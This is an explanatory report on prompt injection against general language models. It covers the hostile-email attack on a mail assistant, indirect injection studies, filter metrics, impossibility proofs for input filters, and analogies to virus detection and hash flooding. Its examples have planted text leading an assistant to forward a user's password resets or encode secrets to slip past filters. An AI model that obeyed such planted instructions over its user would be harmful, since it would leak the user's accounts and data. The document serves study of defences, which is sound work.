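# Prompt Injection: Can General Language Models Be Made Robust When Attackers Choose the Inputs?

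## What prompt injection is and why general models are exposed to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model will read, and that text makes the model act against the wishes of the person or company it works for. The text can be in an email, a web page, a CV or a code comment. An attacker who can get text into the model's input needs neither a password nor a bug in the software.

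A language model is a program that takes text and predicts what comes next. This report is about general models, which follow arbitrary instructions in ordinary language, whereas older systems learned a single task such as sorting spam. Developers increasingly build agents, which are general models connected to tools that let them send email, browse the web or run code.

The standard example is an email assistant. The software developer Simon Willison calls it Marvin in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a series of posts he has kept up since 2022. A user gives the assistant access to a mailbox and asks for a summary of the five latest messages. Four are from colleagues. The fifth is from a stranger, who asks the assistant to search the mailbox for password-reset emails, send a copy of each to an outside address, and then delete the traces. If the assistant complies, the stranger can take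 over the user's accounts, and the user may see only a summary of four emails.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model working for a user can follow a stranger's instructions because of how text reaches the model.

The assistant's developer first writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that describe the job and the available tools. The user then types a request. The application joins the two, puts markers around each piece to record where it came from, and splits the result into tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model handles as numbers. The model computes a likely next token from the sequence so far, adds it to the end, and repeats. In the example, its first output is a request to run a tool that fetches the five latest messages. The application, which is ordinary code, runs that request and adds the five messages to the end of the same sequence,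 inside a marker for tool output. The model then continues from a text that contains the developer's words, the user's, the colleagues' and the stranger's. It should continue with a summary, but if it produces a call to search for password resets instead, the application will run that call just as it ran the first.

No step in this procedure checks who is allowed to give instructions. The markers are also tokens in the same sequence, and they matter only as far as training has taught the model to treat the text inside them differently. An operating system blocks forbidden operations by a fixed rule, while a model has only a learned tendency to refuse them, which may be strong or weak.

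*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how weak the effect of the markers that label text as user input or tool output can be. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. The training passages were identical except for the markers around them, so the probes could learn only the markers' effect on those states. The researchers then wrapped text written by real users in the marker for tool output. The probes still gave it a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool output, because the models' internal states reflected the style of the text rather than its marker. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2% when the planted command registered least as user text to 70% when it registered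 most.

The result covers only four mid-sized models, as they were trained. Better training might still produce a firmer boundary, and Ye and colleagues list this as an open question.

A model can mistake text it retrieves for instructions even when there is no attacker. In 2024 a developer built a chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of one of Willison's programs. When the developer asked it about the meaning of life, it answered as a witty gerbil, because its search step had retrieved release notes containing a sample command that instructed a model to play a gerbil. Willison classed this as an accidental injection, and it was harmless because nobody had chosen the text to do harm.

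### The comparison with SQL injection

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which a line of text given to the model GPT-3 to translate replaced the translation task with a different one. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term "prompt injection", by analogy with an older attack, SQL injection.

Programs use SQL to query databases. A careless programmer builds a query by pasting whatever a visitor typed as a username into the middle of a command. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the username early and add another command, which the database will run even if it deletes a whole table. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder and sends the username separately. The database determines the command's structure first, so it treats the username as data, whatever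 it contains.

Willison wanted the same for language models, with one slot for the instruction and other slots for data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate fields for instruction and input, and that injections in the input field still worked. Separate fields don't help if the model processes their contents as one sequence. In a sample query from *StruQ* (2024), which proposes a defence, the parts are separated only by headings that are themselves text: one precedes the question whether an email is trying to sell something, another precedes the email, and a third marks where the answer goes. Within days of naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to the original post saying that parameterised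 prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the name may mislead security engineers who know SQL injection well. SQL injection can be fixed by making the database treat instructions and data separately, but a language model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish between them. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. In the email example, the stranger cannot open the mailbox, but the assistant can. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C regards language models as they stand as "inherently confusable" and says that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated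 in the way SQL injection was.

### Direct and indirect injection

The first attacks were direct, meaning that the attacker typed into the model's prompt. In September 2022 a recruitment company launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work. Strangers soon sent the bot new instructions, which it followed in its public replies.

The hostile email is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in content that the model later reads for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the person prompting the model was the attacker. Greshake and colleagues built mock applications on GPT-4 and other models, with tools to read and send email, look up an address book and search the web, and showed that planted text could steer them. In one demonstration,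 a hostile email made the assistant send the same message to the user's contacts, so that it could spread from one assistant to the next. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. Its filter let through prompts from a web page that it normally blocked when a user typed them.

Indirect injection is the more serious of the two for an agent because the victim does nothing wrong. In the example, the user only asked for a summary.

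### Injection and jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" for a different attack, the jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get a model to break its developer's rules, for instance by explaining how to make a weapon. Willison wrote in a March 2024 post that an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text with untrusted text. Usage is still loose, however. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection if the user's message imitates a source with more authority, and some techniques work for both attacks.

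A jailbreak filter looks for content that is objectionable whoever asks for it, but a prompt injection in an attacker's email may contain nothing of the kind. "Forward the latest sales figures" is a normal request when it comes from the user and attempted theft when it comes from an outsider. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may block a request for a dangerous recipe but miss the outsider's request for sales figures.

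Several theorems now cited against injection filters were written for jailbreaks, where a set of harmful outputs can at least plausibly be fixed in advance. In the email example, no such set exists until someone specifies who is asking and what that person is allowed to do. A proof about harmful outputs may still apply to injection, but someone has to show that it does.

### What generality adds

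*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines prompt injection in a way that shows why general models are exposed to it. An application joins an instruction *s* and data *x* end to end, written *s* ⊕ *x*, gives the combined text to a model *f*, and returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*). The attacker cannot change *s*, but replaces *x* with an altered text *x′* so that *f*(*s* ⊕ *x′*) accomplishes an injected task instead of the one the user wanted. Under this definition, the injected task can be anything the model is able to do.

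An attacker who fools a spam filter trained only to output "spam" or "not spam" can at most get the wrong label. A general model doing the same job can also summarise, translate and write, and with tools it can search and send messages, so an attacker may be able to make it do any of these instead. Liu and colleagues used seven language tasks as both intended and injected tasks, and tested all 49 pairings on ten models of the time. Their strongest attack scored an average of 0.62 out of 1 on the injected tasks. Larger models were generally easier to hijack, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and attack score, plausibly because they were better at following instructions, including injected ones. Developers have since trained their models to resist injected text, so this correlation may not hold for current systems.

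General models also follow instructions worded in many different ways. An attacker can make the same request in any language, as an order or a polite favour, and with or without the words that a filter looks for. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attack can be reworded in infinitely many ways. The attacker does not have to work out the details either. When Greshake and colleagues planted text that asked Bing Chat to extract a user's real name without raising suspicion, the model made up the small talk itself. A developer could prevent these attacks by building a model that does not follow new instructions in new words, but that would remove the reason for using a general model.

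### How to measure a defence

An input filter is a program that inspects text before the model reads it, and passes, blocks or rewrites it. In the example it stands between the mailbox and the model, and it can fail in two ways. A false positive is a colleague's harmless message that the filter blocks. A false negative is the stranger's message that it lets through. Liu and colleagues turn these into rates:

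- false positive rate = clean texts flagged ÷ all clean texts
- false negative rate = hostile texts missed ÷ all hostile texts

Neither the false positive rate nor the false negative rate means much alone. A filter that blocks every email has a false negative rate of zero but is useless. Even a low false positive rate can mislead, because hostile messages are rare. If one email in 10,000 is hostile, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% will block about a hundred good messages for each bad one it could catch.

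The attack success rate measures the whole system, filter and model together. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test environment for agents, pairs each legitimate task with an attacker's goal and reports the share of pairs in which the attacker succeeds. It can also count a pair as lost if any one of several attacks works, which gives a higher figure for the same system. If each attempt succeeded 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 40% of the time. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per attempt or per scenario, and how many attempts each scenario allowed.

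An attack's success is easier to measure. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo does this for more than 900 combinations of tasks. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated mailbox or bank account, for example whether an email was sent, so no second model is needed to judge the result.

Utility is how well the system still does its legitimate work. *AgentDojo* measures it as the share of user tasks completed when there is no attack, and again under attack, when the agent must complete the user's task without carrying out any of the attacker's. Defences often reduce utility. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a test of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a strong recent model, with and without a filter called PIGuard. A fixed set of attacks, not designed to evade the filter, succeeded in under 10% of cases without the filter and in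 none with it. But the filter also reduced the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks generated against the filtered system then succeeded in 8.2% of cases, more often than the fixed set did without the filter.

### Three views of the problem

There are roughly three views on what can be done. One is that no filter can be fully reliable, because whether a text will turn a general model against its user is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every input. Many model developers take the more practical view that general models can be trained to resist, much as employees learn to recognise a phishing email. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in October 2025 that the company had rewarded its browsing agent in training for ignoring malicious instructions, though in the same statement,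 which Willison reproduces, he called prompt injection an unsolved problem. The third view, which is close to David C's, is that some attacks will get through whatever the training, and that guarantees can come only from limits on the surrounding system, such as keeping powerful tools away from a model that has read a stranger's text. Many developers accept something from each view. The main disagreement is over whether an assistant that reads everyone's email and can also send it will ever be safe enough to use.

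## The argument that filtering inputs is undecidable

The first of the three views rests on an old mathematical proof that no algorithm can work out, for every program, what it will do. A general model can carry out instructions, and a list of instructions is a program. An input filter is an algorithm, so it cannot work out, for every email, what a model will do after reading it. If the argument holds, better engineering won't help, and neither will using a powerful language model as the filter, since that is an algorithm too.

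### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, while one that counts up from ten until it reaches zero never does. The halting problem is to find an algorithm that always determines correctly, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such algorithm exists.

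The proof is by contradiction. Suppose someone has written the algorithm, and call it *D*. A programmer can then write a program *G* that takes the text of any program and uses *D* to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input. If *D* returns "halts", *G* enters an endless loop. If *D* returns "runs forever", *G* stops. When *G* receives its own text, it does the opposite of what *D* returned, so *D* is wrong about at least one program. Running a program doesn't solve the problem either. If it stops, we know that it halts, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop later.

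In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on a program's behaviour, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), a study of how well language models predict whether programs stop, lists memory safety and program equivalence among the properties the theorem covers.

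The proof works by reduction, which means showing that an algorithm for the new question would also solve the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program ever deletes a file. For any program *M*, one can write a new program that runs *M* without any visible effect and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when *M* halts, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for sending an email or any other action.

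Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the reduction with the plan "solve this puzzle, then open the safe", which is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. One such plan, only a few lines long, checks the even numbers from four upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and it had been neither proved nor disproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The safe stayed closed in all the test runs, which lasted up to a million steps, but to certify that the plan is safe however long it runs, a gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture.

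### From programs to emails

The same reduction applies to the email assistant. Suppose a stranger sends an email that describes a computation in ordinary words and tells the assistant to forward the user's password resets if the computation ever finishes. If the assistant follows the instructions exactly, the email is harmful if and only if the computation finishes. A filter that judged all such emails correctly would solve the halting problem.

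Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a general version in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They call a recipient "instructable" if an algorithm can translate any program into a message that makes the recipient carry out that program exactly. For an instructable recipient, no algorithm can decide which messages lead to a harmful action.

An engineer would probably reply that the filter should block any stranger's email about forwarding password resets, whatever computation comes with it. That works for this example, because the filter would stop all of these attacks and would wrongly block only some messages whose computations never finish, which nobody needs.

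The argument is harder to answer when the order is the result of the computation. A stranger can tell the assistant to decode a passage, or work through a series of steps, and then follow the resulting instruction. The email need not contain the words "password" and "forward", and the filter must determine the result to identify the order. It could block every message of this kind, but then it would also block a colleague's request to run a script and act on its output.

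Whether a real assistant is instructable is a separate question. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, calls predicting whether an agent will take a given sensitive action "mathematically equivalent" to the halting problem, because agents with external memory and repeated tool use are Turing complete (able in principle to carry out any computation). This argument is incomplete, since Turing completeness requires unlimited memory and the reduction also requires the agent to execute every step without error or refusal. Amer and colleagues state explicitly that reading documents does not by itself make an agent an instructable recipient, and that being open to prompt injection is a different claim. An assistant with a code interpreter comes closer to meeting the requirements, because the interpreter executes each step exactly, but it still has limited time and memory.

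### The precedent of computer viruses

Security researchers have faced an undecidable filtering problem before. In 1984 Fred Cohen presented a proof that no algorithm can detect every computer virus and flag nothing else. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) covers the theory and several experiments.

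Cohen's proof, set out in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, a page on his website, resembles Turing's. Suppose a procedure *D* correctly identifies viruses. We can then write a program that runs *D* on itself and infects other programs only if *D* classifies it as not a virus. If *D* classifies the program as a virus, it infects nothing and so is not one, but if *D* classifies it as safe, it spreads. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a blog post, compares this result with a later one by David Chess and Steve White. Cohen showed that every detector misclassifies some program, though a different detector might classify that program correctly. Chess and White showed that some individual viruses can change as they spread in such a way that no error-free detector can catch every form.

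Pérez-Acle shows that quite small programs can cause such trouble. If a set of rules never certifies an unsafe program, it also fails to certify some safe program about as long as the rules themselves. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. Pérez-Acle built such programs against four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters. Each program was less than a thousand characters longer than its certifier. No certifier approved the program written against it, and none of the programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps. Withholding approval from a harmless program makes a certifier less useful but not less secure.

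Companies still sold antivirus software, and it was worth buying. Early scanners searched files for byte sequences taken from known viruses, which stopped many copies of those viruses. They did badly on new viruses until someone had captured a sample and sent out an update. Virus writers responded with viruses that changed their own code with each copy. Vendors then added rules for suspicious features and monitored programs as they ran, which caught more viruses but also flagged some legitimate software. Cohen's theorem explains why, after four decades, no vendor can promise to detect every virus without false alarms, and why none ever will.

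Bergstra and Ponse, in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, replace virus detection with a form of risk assessment that an algorithm can decide for a large class of program behaviours. The Linux kernel does something similar for eBPF programs, the small extensions that users load into it. As Pérez-Acle notes, its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Those rejections are acceptable because a programmer can rewrite an extension until it passes. Colleagues who write to an email assistant won't rewrite their messages to satisfy a verifier, so a filter for email cannot be nearly as strict.

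### Semantic censorship

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied undecidability to the filters around language models. They start from a definition. Let Σ\* be the set of all strings and *P* the subset that the model's provider permits. A censorship mechanism is a function *f* with

- *f*(*x*) = *x* if *x* is in *P*
- *f*(*x*) = *x′* otherwise, where *x′* is some permitted string, such as a refusal.

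The mechanism can act on the model's inputs or outputs. Censorship is syntactic if *P* depends on the form of the string, such as whether it contains a word from a list of slurs. It is semantic if *P* depends on the string's meaning, as when a provider forbids instructions for committing a crime.

The first result concerns strings that describe programs. A provider might want to permit only programs whose behaviour belongs to an approved set, which would exclude malware. If the set contains some possible behaviours but not all, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide which program descriptions are permissible. A mechanism that sorted all strings correctly would also sort these descriptions correctly, so no such mechanism exists.

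Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, because these have bounded inputs and outputs and limited memory. If a filter only has to handle finitely many messages, a table listing the right verdict for each one would be a perfect filter. The problem is therefore decidable, although nobody could write out the table, since even messages of 1,000 characters that use only the 26 letters and a space number more than 10 to the power of 1,400. Glukhov and colleagues cite the record of malware detection, not the theorem, as evidence that filtering is difficult in practice.

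Their second result does hold for strings of bounded length. It assumes that the model can apply any invertible transformation a user describes, such as a cipher, to its output before showing it. It also assumes that an encoded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the recipient knows how to decode it. Suppose the provider forbids some strings and permits others, such as "The meeting is at noon". Some invertible transformation turns a forbidden text into that sentence. If the user gave the model that transformation and knows how to reverse it, the sentence delivers the forbidden text. A filter that sees only the output cannot rule this out, so it must forbid the sentence. The same reasoning applies to every permitted string, so the provider must forbid everything or permit everything.

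The proof is valid, but it depends mostly on its second assumption, which makes an innocent sentence forbidden whenever someone might have agreed on a code. An attacker who doesn't know the forbidden text in advance cannot choose a code that turns it into a remark about a meeting. Glukhov and colleagues expect such an attacker to use something like encryption, which produces gibberish that a strict filter could block. The theorem is still a good reason not to rely on scanning an email assistant's outgoing mail for passwords, since an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the model encode them first.

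Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover input filters. A filter that reads the whole conversation would have access to the instructions for the code. To classify those instructions, it would have to determine what they do. The paper's argument that this is undecidable relies on Rice's theorem, which applies to unbounded programs.

Glukhov and colleagues were mainly concerned with jailbreaks, but the argument from Rice's theorem also applies to injection once someone has specified the user, the permissions and the forbidden actions. The theorem assumes that specification because it applies to definite questions about behaviour, such as whether a particular email will make a particular assistant forward a password reset.

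### An argument from Gödel's theorem

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". The proof appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem rather than Rice's theorem. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of mechanically checkable proofs that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

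Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns how far a string can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because a program that prints them has to contain them in some form.

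Chaitin showed that a sound proof system can prove *K*(*x*) > *n* for a particular string only up to some limit on *n*, even though infinitely many strings satisfy it for every *n*. His argument uses a program that searches all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some string *x* has *K*(*x*) > *n*, and then outputs *x*. The program consists of a fixed part of length *c* and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. For large *n*, the total *c* + log₂ *n* is smaller than *n*. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than *n* bits would output a string that no program that short can produce. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists for large *n*.

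Vassilev applies this to a policy Π that blocks a set of prompts Γ_Π. The set is infinite, because an attacker can always lengthen a forbidden prompt with a harmless preamble. Vassilev's main theorem is that for every checker, meaning a procedure that accepts or rejects proposed proofs, there is a truth related to Γ_Π for which it accepts no proof. In the proof, this truth is that every algorithm that outputs a particular blocked prompt *x* is longer than *n*. The rest of the proof is Chaitin's argument, with the search confined to Γ_Π. Vassilev concludes that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy Π".

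The conclusion does not follow. The proof is about the length of the shortest program that could print a prompt, but a filter can block a prompt without establishing that length. It has to establish that the prompt is forbidden. Earlier in the paper, Vassilev gives "*x* is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable" as an example of a truth for the checker, and that is the statement the proof would need to address.

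Vassilev's theorem holds even for a policy that is easy to enforce. Suppose Π forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, and for large *n* no checker can prove that the complexity of any of them exceeds *n*, so the theorem applies. Yet an ordinary text search enforces the policy perfectly. The search in Vassilev's proof also runs through "every prompt *x*" in Γ_Π, which a program can do only if it already has a way of generating the forbidden prompts. So the proof relies on a procedure for recognising forbidden prompts and cannot show that none exists.

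Real policies may be about meaning rather than banned words. Vassilev describes many ways to hide a harmful request, including metaphor, role-play and excessive politeness, and argues that a finite set of rules cannot keep up with the ambiguity of language. That may well be true, but the theorem does not rely on it. Proving undecidability for a policy about what a prompt leads a model to do would require Rice's theorem and its assumptions.

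A second theorem extends the claim to models with finite context windows. Its proof has the same gap and another. In one of its two cases, short algorithms can produce every forbidden prompt, so the statement about length is false. The theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot prove. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't prove the statement, but no sound checker can prove a false statement.

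*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's work, and the problem is easier to see there. Let *P*(*x*) mean that a case *x*, made up of an input, an output and a policy, complies with the policy. Hasan proves that for large *n* no sound proof system can prove the statement "*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*", and infers that no verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. But Chaitin had already shown that "*K*(*x*) > *n*" is unprovable on its own for such *n*, and *P*(*x*) may be easy to prove. If the policy is that a car must stay below 30 km/h, one comparison certifies compliance, however complex the camera image in the input is. Hasan proposes attaching to each case a proof that it complies. If every compliant case had such a proof, a fixed verifier could find it by trying all proofs in turn, and the paper's conclusion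 would be false.

No published criticism of Vassilev's proof seems to have appeared by early December 2026. NIST concludes from the proof that developers should keep looking for new attacks, update their defences, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible whether or not the proof holds, because attackers keep finding prompts that work, as was known before the proof.

### What the theorems rule out

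The argument from Rice's theorem still holds, and Amer and colleagues state most precisely what it proves. Let *B* be the set of forbidden strings. They call a filter sound if it blocks everything in *B*, permissive if it passes everything outside *B*, and exact if it does both. If every finite string can occur, an exact filter exists if and only if *B* is decidable. If *B* is undecidable, every filter is wrong about infinitely many strings, and every sound filter blocks infinitely many harmless ones. Randomness doesn't help, because any randomized filter is still wrong with probability at least one half on some string.

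The theorem is about a model's outputs, and it assumes that any string can occur as an output, which is not obviously true. The assumption is more plausible for inputs, because an attacker can write anything that fits in an email.

Several kinds of filter remain possible. A filter can detect banned phrases exactly in one step per character. If messages have a maximum length, an exact filter exists for that length, although no general method constructs one from the length alone. If programs have a time limit, a filter can run each one up to the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this on some short programs. Other proofs, based on cryptography, limit what fast filters can do even when inputs are bounded.

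The theorem rules out a filter that always gives an answer and is right about every message. It assumes that messages can be of any length, that the model can carry out any computation they describe, and that whether a message is forbidden depends on what the model would do after reading it. The theorem sets no lower limit on how often a filter errs in ordinary use, but how reassuring that is depends on who chooses the inputs.

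## Why rare worst cases matter when an attacker chooses the input

The proof that exact filtering is undecidable doesn't settle whether a filter will stop attackers, though people draw opposite conclusions from it. A filter can fail very rarely on ordinary email and still be easy to beat, so the rarity of troublesome inputs doesn't make a good filter sufficient. Attackers won't necessarily beat every filter either, because a filter's failing inputs may be ones that nobody will ever find.

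### Undecidable problems in everyday use

The optimists can point to tools that programmers rely on. A type checker reads a program before it runs and rejects it if it might, for example, divide a name by a number. Whether a program will ever do that is undecidable, but type checkers work well because most programmers write code that is easy to follow. Termination provers try to prove that a program halts. They succeed on much ordinary code because a typical loop goes through a list once and stops, and programmers don't write Turing's program *G* by accident.

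Averages can be just as favourable for problems that are decidable but slow to solve in the worst case. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Every known method takes exponentially long on some networks. But *The Challenger-Solver game* (Gurevich, 1989) reports that a simple method takes 197 steps on average over all networks with a given number of points, however large that number is. Large random networks nearly always contain four points that are all linked to one another, which cannot be coloured with three colours, so the method soon finds that there is no solution. An opponent who chooses the networks can leave such groups out, and the average then gives no indication of how long the method will take.

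Colouring is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Computational Complexity (2024), a blog on the theory of computing, pointed out that software can solve the NP problems that come up in practice, yet this hasn't broken cryptography, which depends on some NP problems being hard. Cryptographers deliberately choose problems that are hard to solve, which nobody does when drawing up a delivery schedule.

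### Three measures of error

Let *F* be a filter and *D* the mix of emails that ordinarily arrives. Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- average error = Pr[*F* is wrong about *x*], where *x* is an email drawn at random from *D*
- worst-case error = 1 if *F* is wrong about at least one possible email, and 0 otherwise
- adversarial error *A*(*q*) = Pr[a searcher finds a hostile email that *F* passes, using at most *q* attempts]

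Suppose a filter is wrong about one ordinary email in a million. Someone who gets 100 emails a day will see one mistake about every 27 years, and that mistake may only block a newsletter. The filter's worst-case error is 1 because it fails on at least one email, but this user has little reason to care.

Now a stranger opens an account with the same service and sends hostile emails to it to see which ones get through. How long this takes depends on more than the filter's average error. Suppose that wording a hostile email involves 20 choices with two options each, such as formal or casual, and that the filter catches every combination except one. There are 2²⁰ combinations, or 1,048,576, so the filter misses about one in a million. If each test shows only whether the email got through, the stranger has to try combinations one by one, which takes about 524,000 tests on average, or about six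 days at one test a second.

But suppose the service also displays a suspicion score, and each right choice lowers it a little. The stranger can then change one choice at a time and keep the changes that lower the score. This takes 21 tests, one for the starting version and one for each choice. The average and worst-case errors haven't changed, but the search now takes 21 seconds. Real filters presumably lie between these extremes, and researchers run experiments with adaptive attackers to find out where.

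An email that gets through the filter once will get through every time until someone changes the filter. If an attacker sends 1,000 copies of it among the next million emails, the error rate rises to about one in a thousand. The attacker can raise the rate without any change to the filter because the rate also depends on which emails arrive.

A few days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) argued in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* that a defence that works 99% of the time is no good for security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1% and find it. He allowed that 95% might be enough for some applications. If an attack can only produce a silly answer that the attacker alone will read, the 5% of failures do little harm.

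### The precedent of hash tables

Programmers had already met this problem in a simpler setting, the hash table, which stores items so that a program can find them quickly. The program computes a number, called a hash, from each item's name and uses it to choose one of many buckets. As long as the items are spread out, each bucket holds only a few, and a lookup takes about the same time however large the table is. If all the items land in one bucket, the program must check them one by one, and storing *n* items takes about *n*²/2 comparisons. With random names this practically never happens. The probability that *n* items all land in the same bucket out of *b* is (1/*b*)ⁿ⁻¹, which for ten items and 1,000 buckets is 10⁻²⁷.

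Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, triggered the worst case on purpose. They prepared about 90,000 short strings that all had the same hash in one version of the programming language Perl. That version took 6,506 seconds, almost two hours, to store them. Another version of Perl, with a different hash function, stored the same strings in under two seconds. Crosby and Wallach also prepared strings against the second version, and those were slow to store only in that version.

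Crosby and Wallach found 46 eight-letter strings with a hash of zero in half an hour on a 450 MHz computer. With this hash function, joining these strings produced more strings with a hash of zero, so combinations of three supplied about 97,000. They also attacked Bro, a program that watches a network for intruders. Chosen packets, sent at less than the speed of a dial-up modem, made Bro drop 71% of its traffic, which could have let a second attack pass unseen.

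The same kind of attack did less harm to Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages. It raised the time for 143,000 requests from 10.55 to 14.57 minutes.

The remedy was secret randomness. When a program starts, it picks a random key, and the key selects one hash function from a large family. Crosby and Wallach recommended "universal" families, in which any two different strings *x* and *y* satisfy

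Pr[*h*ₖ(*x*) = *h*ₖ(*y*)] ≤ ε

for some small ε, where the probability is over the random choice of the key *k*. The earlier reassurance about hash tables was an average over inputs, which an attacker can choose. This one is an average over keys, which the program chooses, so it holds for every pair of strings that an attacker picks without knowing anything about the key. Crosby and Wallach assumed that attackers have the program's source code, and kept only the key secret.

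Aumasson and Bernstein, who designed the hash function SipHash for this purpose, questioned whether the key would stay secret from attackers. A lookup takes slightly longer if the string shares a bucket with another, so an attacker who can time lookups can learn which strings collide. With the functions Crosby and Wallach recommended, each collision gives an equation about the key, and with a moderate number of guesses the attacker can then compute as many more collisions as they want.

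SipHash is meant to stay unpredictable even if attackers see the bucket of every string they try. They can still try strings at random and keep those that collide, but to collect *n* colliding strings they have to send about *n*² strings. To gather 90,000, as in the attack on Perl, they would have to send about eight billion, so the worst case still exists but is impractical to reach.

### Can a filter have a secret key?

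A developer could try the same remedy on a filter by training many versions and giving each customer one at random. To match the guarantee for hash tables, the versions *F*ₖ would have to satisfy Pr[*F*ₖ passes *x*] ≤ ε for every hostile email *x*. No one knows how to build such a family of filters that judge meaning.

Every hash function in a family stores items correctly, and changing the key only changes which strings are slow, so a programmer can make the functions as different as possible. But the versions of a filter are all supposed to reach the same verdict on the same email. If they learned from similar examples, an email that fools one may well fool most of the others, and then keeping secret which one is in use doesn't help.

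Something similar has happened with hash functions. *Hash-flooding DoS reloaded*, a 2012 talk at the 29C3 conference, presented "universal multicollision" attacks that worked on two popular hash functions even when they used a random key. In 2025, Ubuntu's security notice *CVE-2025-27209* warned that attackers could generate collisions in version 24 of Node.js, a system for running web servers, without knowing the key. *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* (Cheung, 2026) traces that flaw to constants that were fixed in the code but should have been random.

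Cheung also describes a flaw that the Node.js developers fixed in March 2026. Strings that look like whole numbers had a hash with no key, and a message of about 2 MB could freeze a fast laptop for half a minute. The developers first considered combining each number with a secret one by XOR, which flips some of its bits. This would have achieved little, because the table uses only the last bits of the hash, and two numbers that end in the same bits still do so after the same flips. They settled on a function that mixes all the bits over several rounds, because the secret has to affect the property that the attacker exploits, in this case which numbers end in the same bits.

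A better comparison for an email filter is the Bloom filter, a compact record of a set, such as a list of approved senders. It accepts every sender on the list, but to save memory it also wrongly accepts a small proportion ε of other addresses. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, point out that the usual guarantee of this error rate covers only an address fixed in advance. A spammer can send test messages to a personal account and learn from the results, and may then find far more accepted addresses than the number of tests.

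Naor and Yogev therefore define security as a game. The attacker chooses the set of *n* items, makes *t* queries that can each depend on earlier answers, and then names a new item *x*\*. The filter is (*n*, *t*, ε)-resilient if the probability that it wrongly accepts *x*\* is at most ε. This means the *t* queries don't raise the attacker's chance of success above the ordinary error rate.

Such filters exist if the basic tools of cryptography exist. The filter scrambles every address with a secret key before storing it or looking it up, which takes a few extra bits of memory and increases the error negligibly. A filter can resist even an attacker with unlimited computing power, but its memory has to grow with the number of queries it must withstand.

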